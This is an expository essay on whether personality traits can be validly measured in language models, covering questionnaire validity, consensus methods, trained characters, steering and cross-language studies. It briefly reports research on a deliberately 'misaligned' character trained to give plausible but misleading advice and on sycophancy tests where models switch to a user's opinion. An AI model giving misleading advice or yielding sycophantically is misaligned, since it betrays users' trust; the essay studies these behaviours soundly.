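A panel can only choose from the words on its list, and experts often write the list. To describe people, psychologists can start with the well-tested Big Five. In two recent projects, researchers collected data to test descriptions that looked suitable for language models.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, began with a content review, which checks whether a questionnaire's items suit what it is supposed to measure. Big Five items written for people failed, while items adapted for language models could pass. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) give some of the figures in *The Artificial Personality Model*. On an index where 0.80 is the usual pass mark, one established human questionnaire and a "Machine Personality Inventory" drawn from the same kind of material both scored 0.29. An item such as "keeps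 things neat and tidy" evidently doesn't mean much for a chatbot.

Zierahn and colleagues then gave the best of the adapted questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in total scores. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so a chart with a separate bar for each of a model's four traits would mostly show the same thing four times.

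The reviewers may not have made a mistake. A person can tell from reading an item whether it makes sense to say about a model. But a list of traits also depends on whether models differ in that respect and whether the item goes with the others under the same heading, which can't be learned from reading it. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about earlier models, whose answers also didn't reproduce the human five-factor pattern.

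The merged trait may be something like being a good assistant. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that the training seemed to move scores towards socially desirable traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire for models from twelve candidate dimensions and found five factors that replicated well. One factor, "responsiveness", drew on eleven of the twelve dimensions, and Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. If "patient", "candid" and "thorough" rise and fall together, a test that makes readers choose one per reply will show differences that may not exist in the assistant's behaviour.

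All of this evidence comes from models' answers about themselves, so it is limited evidence about their writing. In Contreras's data, the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on scenario questions, even for the same dimension (mean correlation −0.07). *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes the claim in its title. So the traits may have merged because of how models fill in questionnaires, and readers might still be able to tell the traits apart in the models' replies.

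Zierahn's team had also argued, in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), that models' answers to personality tests don't fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. The argument and the data support the same conclusion, but they aren't fully independent opinions because the same four researchers produced both.

Dregger and colleagues studied how users see chatbots, which is closer to a matching test. They based their model of artificial personality on an earlier study in which experts rated how relevant various traits are to machines. The experts rated extraversion and agreeableness as most relevant, and neuroticism and openness as less so. They also valued humour and honesty, which the Big Five leaves out. The resulting model has seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. The researchers wrote 127 questionnaire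 items to measure these dimensions, and four experts in human–computer interaction helped cut the items to 90.

In the first of three experiments, 172 people asked a GPT-4o chatbot for film recommendations and then rated it on all 90 items. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people rate alike, produced six interpretable dimensions. Extraversion wasn't one of them. Its "positive energy" items were grouped with agreeableness, perhaps because users saw an energetic chatbot as a nice one. Honesty wasn't a separate dimension either. The items on manipulation and control formed a dimension that the researchers named Machiavellianism.

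This is far from conclusive. The experiment had fewer than two participants per item, which is very few for a factor analysis. The researchers varied only the chatbot's humour, so there may have been little extraversion or honesty for users to disagree about, although they had not varied conscientiousness either, and it emerged as expected. A second experiment, in which 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a returned package, produced no stable structure, and the researchers accept that the sample may have been too small.

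From three experiments with 395 participants in total, Dregger and colleagues conclude that agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carry over from people to machines. Extraversion, one of the two traits the experts had rated most relevant, did not emerge as a dimension that users distinguished from the rest. This result is more credible because it went against the original seven-part model, which Dregger had devised.

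The humour conditions work almost like a confusion matrix. The researchers borrowed an established distinction between styles of humour and instructed different chatbots to use each one. Users then rated how much of every style they had seen:

| Instructed style | Rated aggressive | Rated affiliative | Rated self-defeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 4.00 | 2.87 | 2.64 |
| Affiliative | 2.29 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
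| Self-defeating | 2.25 | 3.47 | 3.49 |

Users easily recognised the aggressive chatbot, but they hardly distinguished the affiliative chatbot's friendly jokes from the self-defeating chatbot's self-deprecating ones. On average, they rated the self-defeating chatbot higher for affiliative humour than the affiliative chatbot, although the researchers report no significant difference. The experts' distinction may be sound psychology, but if users don't perceive it, it is of little use to a developer who wants to describe how the assistant comes across.

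Dregger and colleagues also object to rating chatbots with isolated adjectives. They argue that a list of words leaves each trait's meaning ambiguous and gives designers little to act on, so their own items describe behaviour. Their criticism applies to matching tests, where a reader has to decide alone what "patient" means.

### When can agreement replace an answer key?

Anthropologists have worked out conditions under which agreement alone is enough to recover an answer key. They often lack a key of their own. A researcher who asks people in an unfamiliar town which illnesses are contagious, for example, has no list of the local answers to mark their replies against. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder set out the method, now known as *cultural consensus theory*, in "Culture as Consensus" (1986).

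It has three conditions. The same answer key must apply to all the judges. The judges must answer independently, so that two people who don't know an answer agree only by luck. And each judge's competence, *D*, the chance of knowing an answer instead of guessing, must be the same for every question, though it may vary between judges.

If there are *L* options, two judges will then give the same answer at a rate of

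*D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*.

The experimenter can observe this rate and solve for *D*₁*D*₂. With three judges she has three such products, which is enough to find each judge's competence. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla label many replies with one of four adjectives:

| Pair | Same answer | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 65.5% | 0.54 |
| Ann and Carla | 58.75% | 0.45 |
| Ben and Carla | 47.5% | 0.30 |

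Ann's competence is √(0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30) = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla, and it doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers.

The experimenter can then give better judges more weight. Each judge's answer multiplies the odds in favour of that option by

(1 + (*L* − 1)*D*) / (1 − *D*),

which is 37 for Ann, 7 for Ben and 5 for Carla. If Ann calls a reply "patient" while Ben and Carla both call it "formal", the odds are 37 to 35 in favour of "patient". Ann just outweighs the other two.

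The calculation goes badly wrong if the judges aren't independent. If Ben and Carla learned their definitions from the same textbook and always give the same answer, and each agrees with Ann only 40% of the time, the products become 1 for Ben and Carla and 0.2 for the other two pairs. The formula then gives Ben and Carla a competence of 1 and Ann 0.2, even if Ann is nearly always right and the textbook is wrong.

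Something like this seems to have happened with the Dennett experts. If 25 experts each had a 51% chance of choosing correctly, and their errors were spread evenly over the four machine answers, a machine answer would get more votes than Dennett's on fewer than one question in a hundred. This happened on two of the ten questions. Some questions must have been much harder than others, or some machine answers must have fooled many experts at once. Either breaks the conditions, and is detectable only because there is a real answer key.

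Experts on an assistant's character probably wouldn't judge it independently. They have read the same published constitution and the same news stories, and may all have heard that Claude is supposed to be curious. Adding model judges wouldn't fix this, since they learned from much of the same text. Each expert's competence would also vary by trait. A recruiter on the panel may be excellent at judging "candid" and no better than anyone else at judging "playful", so a single competence score for her would be misleading.

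The condition that all judges share one answer key is also doubtful. A philosopher may use "honest" only for sincere assertion, while a user may mean that the assistant admits its mistakes, so the two would be answering different questions. Researchers also disagree about which traits to ask about. The machine-specific models that Dregger and colleagues review include one with ten dimensions and one that its creators cut from eight to five, as well as the five dimensions that Contreras found. An experimenter can partly check for separate keys by looking for groups of judges who agree among themselves but not with other groups.

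When all three conditions hold, the method recovers what a group believes, whether or not the belief is true. If everyone in the town is convinced that a harmless rash is contagious, the recovered key will list the rash as contagious. That is the right answer for an anthropologist studying the town, but it would mislead a doctor. A developer who asks how a reply comes across to a group of experts is in the anthropologist's position, while a user deciding whether to rely on the assistant's verdict about a cover letter is closer to the doctor's.

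## Does the matched trait show up in other tasks and under pressure?

A user who trusts an assistant's verdict on a cover letter may well bring it a contract or a business plan later. If the assistant is disposed to be candid, it should tell unwelcome truths about those too. Even an expert panel can't establish this by agreeing about four replies to one letter, so the experimenter has to test the assistant in other situations.

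For "candid", the claim predicts at least the following:

| Situation | What a candid assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A new task | Point out that a business plan doesn't mention any customers |
| A long conversation | Name a fault in the tenth draft as readily as in the first |
| Another language | Report the same faults in Hindi as in English |
| Agentic work, where a model carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor | Admit that some of its tests failed, though the user hoped to hear that the program works |
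| An instruction to drop the character | Soften its tone, but still not call a bad letter ready |

A failure in the last row is weaker evidence against the trait than a failure in the others, because an instruction can hide a disposition without removing it, as the one-sentence limit did at the help desk. Researchers have tested some rows much more than others. None of the experiments below tests agentic work, though Maiya and colleagues mention that a deeper study could include it.

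### "Do not role-play"

Maiya and colleagues tested whether models keep a trained character when told to drop it. They reasoned that if training has changed a model deeply enough, the character should appear even when the model isn't playing a part. They had models trained on each of eleven characters answer 500 prompts not used in training, then answer the same prompts with one of eight instructions added. One instruction was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Others called for a neutral tone, or for the style of "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

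A classifier, which was a small language model trained for the purpose, then assigned each reply to one of the eleven characters. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines two proportions. For the humorous character, *precision* is the share of replies labelled humorous that really came from the humorous model, and *recall* is the share of the humorous model's replies that got the label. Then

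F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses among eleven equally common characters scores about 0.09.

The experiment compared four ways of giving a model a character:

- **System prompt:** The model reads the character's constitution before the conversation.
- **Activation steering:** The researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes.
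- **Distillation only:** The model trains on another model's in-character replies.
- **Full training:** After distillation, the model writes 12,000 texts in character, including diary entries, letters to its former self and conversations with a copy of itself, and then trains on those. The researchers call this stage *introspection*.

Characters set by a system prompt broke easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training gave the highest scores on average, and the full training method did better than distillation alone.

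Another test put pressure on the character in a different way. The original, untrained model wrote the first reply, so the conversation started out of character. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. These are the F1 scores for its reply:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

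Language models tend to continue in a conversation's existing style, so even 0.66 is respectable. Introspection removed more than half of the remaining shortfall in all three models. This is good evidence that the character no longer depends on starting a new conversation, although the conversations had only two turns.

The results with the eight instructions are harder to interpret because the instructions don't all require the same thing. One is to respond only "in a way that feels most like you". If training has made joking the model's default, it can follow that instruction by joking. Another is to try very hard to be neutral, and a model that keeps joking is disobeying it. The average over all eight counts both as success. But developers generally want an assistant to change its manner when a user asks. A company that sells a candid assistant would want it to drop the bluntness on request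 and still report the faults. The classifier can't check whether it does both, because it only learned to tell characters apart.

### Why eleven labels don't show that the words fit

The classifier learned from replies by the same eleven characters, labelled with the names the researchers had given them. A high score therefore shows that the replies under pressure still differ from one another and resemble the ones the models wrote without it, which is evidence of persistence. But it doesn't show that the labels fit the replies. If somebody swapped the labels "loving" and "sarcastic" throughout the training and test data, human readers would object at once, but the average F1 score would stay the same.

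The classifier can also use any regularity that separates the characters. In the published examples, the remorseful model repeatedly apologises and asks for forgiveness, and the nonchalant model opens with "Oh man". Maiya and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the three models because they had noticed that traits come out differently in each. This probably improved the scores, but it also let each classifier learn one model's mannerisms. Since the classifiers had no "none of these" option, they had to assign even a bland reply to one of the eleven characters.

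Human readers could supply the missing part. If they chose "loving" for the ordinary replies, and the classifier grouped the replies under pressure with those, the readers would probably choose "loving" again. Showing them the replies under pressure would be safer than assuming so.

The same paper contains some evidence that doesn't depend on judging tone. The researchers gave three of the characters standard ability tests to check that the training had done no general damage. One of the tests, TruthfulQA, has questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

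| TruthfulQA score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Misaligned | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| Flourishing | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Loving | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |

The misaligned character's constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, and its score dropped by 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. So this trait showed up in a task where tone plays no part. The *flourishing* character is supposed to tell hard truths, but it was no more truthful on this test than the original models, and in Qwen it was clearly less truthful. This is only weak evidence that the trait is missing, because a candid assistant can still be wrong about the facts, and the score of Qwen's loving version dropped just as much. Still, a developer couldn't use these results to claim that the flourishing models are more truthful.

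### Agreeable on paper

*The Personality Illusion*, by Han and colleagues, compares what models report about themselves with what they do. The researchers gave twelve models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, and then a set of tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
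- **Social bias:** It pairs words for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** It answers factual questions, half of them altered to include invented things, and states its confidence. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares its confidence before and after it reviews the answer.
- **Sycophancy:** It answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. The score depends on whether it switches to the user's side.

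Research on people gives an expected direction for most associations between traits and behaviour. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. Only about 24% of the associations between a model's self-reported traits and its behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the significance tests were sound, chance would have made only about 5% of the associations significant, so the self-reports may carry some information about behaviour, though not the information that the trait words would lead us to expect.

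The biggest models matched the human direction more often. The smaller Llama and Qwen models did so 43% to 50% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 68% and the largest Qwen model 82%. Only the last figure was clearly above chance, and with twelve models there is about a one in four chance that at least one would appear so by luck. All of these models are now old, and Han and colleagues did not test any that reason at length before answering.

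The comparison with people has a more serious weakness than the models' age, because the findings about people concern differences between individuals, while Han and colleagues fitted their statistics to one language model at a time. For each model, they compared 27 runs that differed only in the system prompt, the amount of randomness and the repetition. A model that reported being agreeable and behaved agreeably in all 27 runs would show no correlation, because neither measure would vary. The researchers also found that training models to be assistants makes their self-reports less variable, which would add to the problem. The low figures for single models are therefore weak evidence that those models lack traits, although associations were also rare and inconsistent when the researchers analysed groups of models together.

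Their other experiment avoids this weakness because it changes the trait on purpose. They prompted the models to be agreeable, using three different wordings, and then asked how well a model's scores gave away the presence of the prompt. In one analysis, each standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by

e^3.95 ≈ 52.

A standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by e^0.03 ≈ 1.03, which is almost no change. The largest effect on sycophancy with any wording was 0.32, or a factor of about 1.4. A prompt to be self-regulated also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

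This is close to the situation in the cover-letter test, where a prompt also supplies the trait. If a prompt can change a model's description of itself this much while hardly changing its decisions, readers could match its texts perfectly and still not know what it will do. However, giving in to a user about a moral dilemma may be a poor measure of agreeableness, since a kind person can hold firm opinions. As Cronbach and Meehl warned, a prediction can fail because the theory connecting the trait to the task is wrong.

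A later study suggests that the choice of task matters. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on research with three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation, while the other traits had a limited effect. Cooperation is much closer than sycophancy to the ordinary meaning of "agreeable".

Researchers led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind are also more positive. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) presents their work on 18 models as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, they checked whether test scores were related to the models' behaviour in real-world tasks. One task was writing social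 media posts, which largely shows how a model sounds, whereas Han and colleagues mostly scored decisions. Both findings could be right if a trait carries over to a model's prose more readily than to its choices. Contreras found that 25 models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios, which is another reason for caution about self-reports in newer systems.

### Turning up extraversion from the inside

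Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tried to change a trait without using a prompt. They first had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and explain its answers. This gave them a set of trait scores and a description for every character. They then had the model answer ten ordinary questions in keeping with each description, and recorded its internal activity. For each trait, they looked for a direction *w* in that activity that best predicted the scores:

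score = *w* · activity + constant.

When the researchers gave the model trait adjectives, the directions cleanly separated words for the high end of each trait from words for the low end. To steer the model, they added a multiple α of a direction to its activity, keeping α between −0.4 and 0.4 because the model wrote gibberish outside that range.

The main test of steering was a forced choice. The model saw ten statements, five extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and five introverted ("I don't talk a lot"), and had to select the five that suited it best. With the most reliable version of the direction, increasing α shifted the model's choices from one set of statements to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements whatever the value of α.

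Steering also seemed to do very little when the model answered open questions, such as one about a time it had to make a difficult decision. This result is less certain because Frising and Balcells looked through the outputs without scoring them. They suggest that personality may be hard to see in such answers, or that the context of the question may override the steering.

The forced choice was also a favourable test, since half of its statements came from the questionnaire the researchers had used to find the directions. The format can make a slight leaning look large. The model's choices changed in steps as α increased, so a small increase near one of the steps could replace an introverted statement with an extraverted one. In an open answer, the same increase might change only a word or two. A developer who shows that an assistant picks "candid" statements from a list has therefore shown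 very little about how candid it will be when it replies to cover letters.

### The same request in Hindi and in Russian

The best evidence on language comes from Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), which sampled 309,815 real conversations in which users had asked for something subjective. The sample drew equally on three versions of Claude and twenty languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values the assistant had expressed in each conversation. The researchers then used a statistical method to find four axes that summarise which values tend to occur together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution.

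Claude came across somewhat differently in different languages, even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and more praise for people's work, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests, as an example, that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may get different impressions of how good it is.

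The study's axis with "candor" in its name mostly measures whether Claude is open about its uncertainty and errors. Candid criticism of a user's work, such as a cover letter, belongs on the axis from warmth to rigor, where languages differed most. An English-speaking panel could therefore be right that Claude is candid about cover letters, even if applicants who write in Hindi get gentler feedback.

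The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked the method by hand and with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some remaining bias between languages. Anthropic is also encouraged that the results match people's impressions of the models. The Decoder notes that this isn't an independent check, since the profiles largely match Anthropic's own descriptions.

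A 2026 paper in *Royal Society Open Science* used a questionnaire to study the effect of language. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a 60-item Big Five test 30 times in each language. Out of a maximum of 5, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81. Such small differences can be statistically reliable if a chatbot gives nearly the same answers every time, but no user would notice them. The paper and Anthropic's study, which Digital Trends treats as supporting each other, do so only slightly, because the paper is about how chatbots describe themselves and the study is about how Claude replies.

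In *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, Dolan (2026) also describes a study in which models gave more relationship-focused answers to prompts in Chinese and more individualistic and analytical answers to prompts in English. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes* reports that ChatGPT's apparent personality also changed with the country of the English speaker it was talking to. Testing an assistant only with British users therefore may not show how it behaves with other English speakers.

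### The tenth draft

A trait can also fade within a single conversation. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots system prompts, had them talk to each other, and found that the chatbots drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Han and colleagues cite other work in which the effects of a persona prompt often wore off over longer interactions. These results are from older models with prompted characters. The two-turn test suggests that trained characters would last longer, but it doesn't show how much longer.

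A model's character can shift with the subject of a conversation as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis*, which mapped 275 kinds of character, found that models tended to leave the assistant role when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. An applicant who has spent an hour telling the assistant how badly the job search is going may be talking to a somewhat different character from the one readers saw in the matching test. An experimenter could check this by introducing the same faulty letter at the first, tenth and thirtieth turn and counting the faults the assistant names. She should score tone separately, because an assistant can be gentler with an upset user and still be candid.

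Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models described themselves more flatteringly when they received more of a questionnaire's questions at once, presumably because the purpose of the test became more obvious. Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* describes TRAIT, a test meant to avoid this problem, which has 8,000 questions about scenarios that are not in the models' training data. Answers can also change between tests. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* summarises research in which Llama 3 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent over time, while GPT-4 and Gemini were less so.

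### The dispute over human traits

Psychologists had the same argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed how well behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another, and concluded that the correlations rarely exceed about 0.3. One classic source was a 1920s study in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between one test of honesty and another was about 0.23, so whether a child copied answers in class was a poor predictor of whether the same child would steal.

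If assistants are like this, a matching test on cover letters predicts very little about how they handle contracts. In later work with Yuichi Shoda, Mischel argued that each person has a stable pattern of responses to particular situations. A child might be curt with adults who give warnings but friendly with other children, for example. It might be better to describe an assistant this way too, as "candid about code and gentle about poems" rather than just "candid", because users could rely on that description.

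Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that Mischel's critics and supporters had been looking at single acts, which are as unreliable as single questions in an exam. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, it became much more predictable. The formula is the one for averaging readers. If single acts correlate at 0.23, the average of twenty acts has a reliability of

20 × 0.23 / (1 + 19 × 0.23) ≈ 0.86.

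Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that it matters which observations are averaged. In their study of college students, averages of repeated observations of the same kind of behaviour were stable, but the correlations between different kinds of situation stayed low.

Epstein's remedy is cheap for models, because an experimenter can collect a thousand replies in an afternoon. Mischel and Peake's objection tells her which thousand to collect. Suppose that an assistant's rate of candour varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that single replies to the same task vary with a standard deviation of 40. (Both figures are invented.) If all thousand replies are about cover letters, her estimate of the assistant's general candour has a standard error of

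√(20²/1 + 40²/1000) ≈ 20 points.

With twenty replies to each of fifty tasks, it is

√(20²/50 + 40²/1000) ≈ 3 points.

William Fleeson's work explains how Mischel and Epstein could both be right. In his 2001 research, people recorded their behaviour several times a day. The typical person showed nearly the whole range of a trait within a couple of weeks, acting quite shy at one moment and quite outgoing at another. Yet each person's average hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of behaviour. An extravert's distribution is higher than an introvert's, but the two overlap a great deal.

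In Anthropic's figures for its models, Sonnet 4.6 was on average 0.14 standard deviations towards deference on the axis from deference to caution, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If the conversations follow a normal curve, a random one with Sonnet 4.6 would be more deferential than a random one with Opus 4.7 only about 61% of the time. Opus 4.7 is more cautious on average across thousands of conversations, but in a single pair, Sonnet 4.6 would often be the more cautious one. A user with one cover letter gets one reply, so a developer should also report how often the assistant is evasive, which can differ a lot between two assistants with the same average.

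### Two traits and two methods

In "Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix" (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test whether two measures of a trait measure the same thing. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods that have little in common, then compare all the correlations. For example, two measures of candour should agree with each other, and should do so more than either agrees with a measure of patience.

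Imagine that an experimenter does this for a large number of assistants. For the matching scores, readers see ordinary replies and choose between "candid" and "tactful", and separately between "patient" and "brisk". (A single list of four words would make the scores ipsative and push the correlation down.) For the behaviour scores, she counts the planted faults that each assistant names, and how often its fifth explanation of a tax form still tries something new. These are invented results:

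| | Candid, matching | Patient, matching | Candid, behaviour | Patient, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Candid, matching** | (0.85) | | | |
| **Patient, matching** | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| **Candid, behaviour** | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.75) | |
| **Patient, behaviour** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.70) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Measurements of the same trait by two methods correlate at 0.35 for candour and 0.40 for patience. Both correlations are well above zero, which is Campbell and Fiske's first requirement. A developer who checked only this could report that readers' choice of "candid" predicts how many faults an assistant names.

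The next comparison is with the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.30 and 0.25. Readers' choice of "patient" predicts the number of faults named almost as well as their choice of "candid" does. The most damaging result is the 0.60 correlation between the two matching scores. Readers very often find the same assistants candid and patient, although the two traits are only weakly correlated in behaviour (0.15). Readers are evidently responding to something that makes an assistant seem both candid and patient, perhaps just how pleasant its replies are. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain this, because correcting for it raises the 0.35 to 0.44 but also raises the 0.60 to 0.73.

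The matrix only works if the methods are different. The Cambridge and Google DeepMind researchers gave their models two personality questionnaires, which is a sensible check. But a model that tends to present itself well can do so on both, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a questionnaire and a count of faults. Agreement between two model judges from the same company is also weaker evidence, because the judges may share biases.

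The experiment also needs many assistants. Maiya and colleagues have released 33 trained models, eleven characters in each of three base models, which is enough for a first attempt. With 33 models, a correlation of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the experimenter couldn't distinguish it from 0.30. The eleven characters were also meant to be very different. Commercial assistants resemble one another much more closely, so the same measures would probably correlate less strongly among them.
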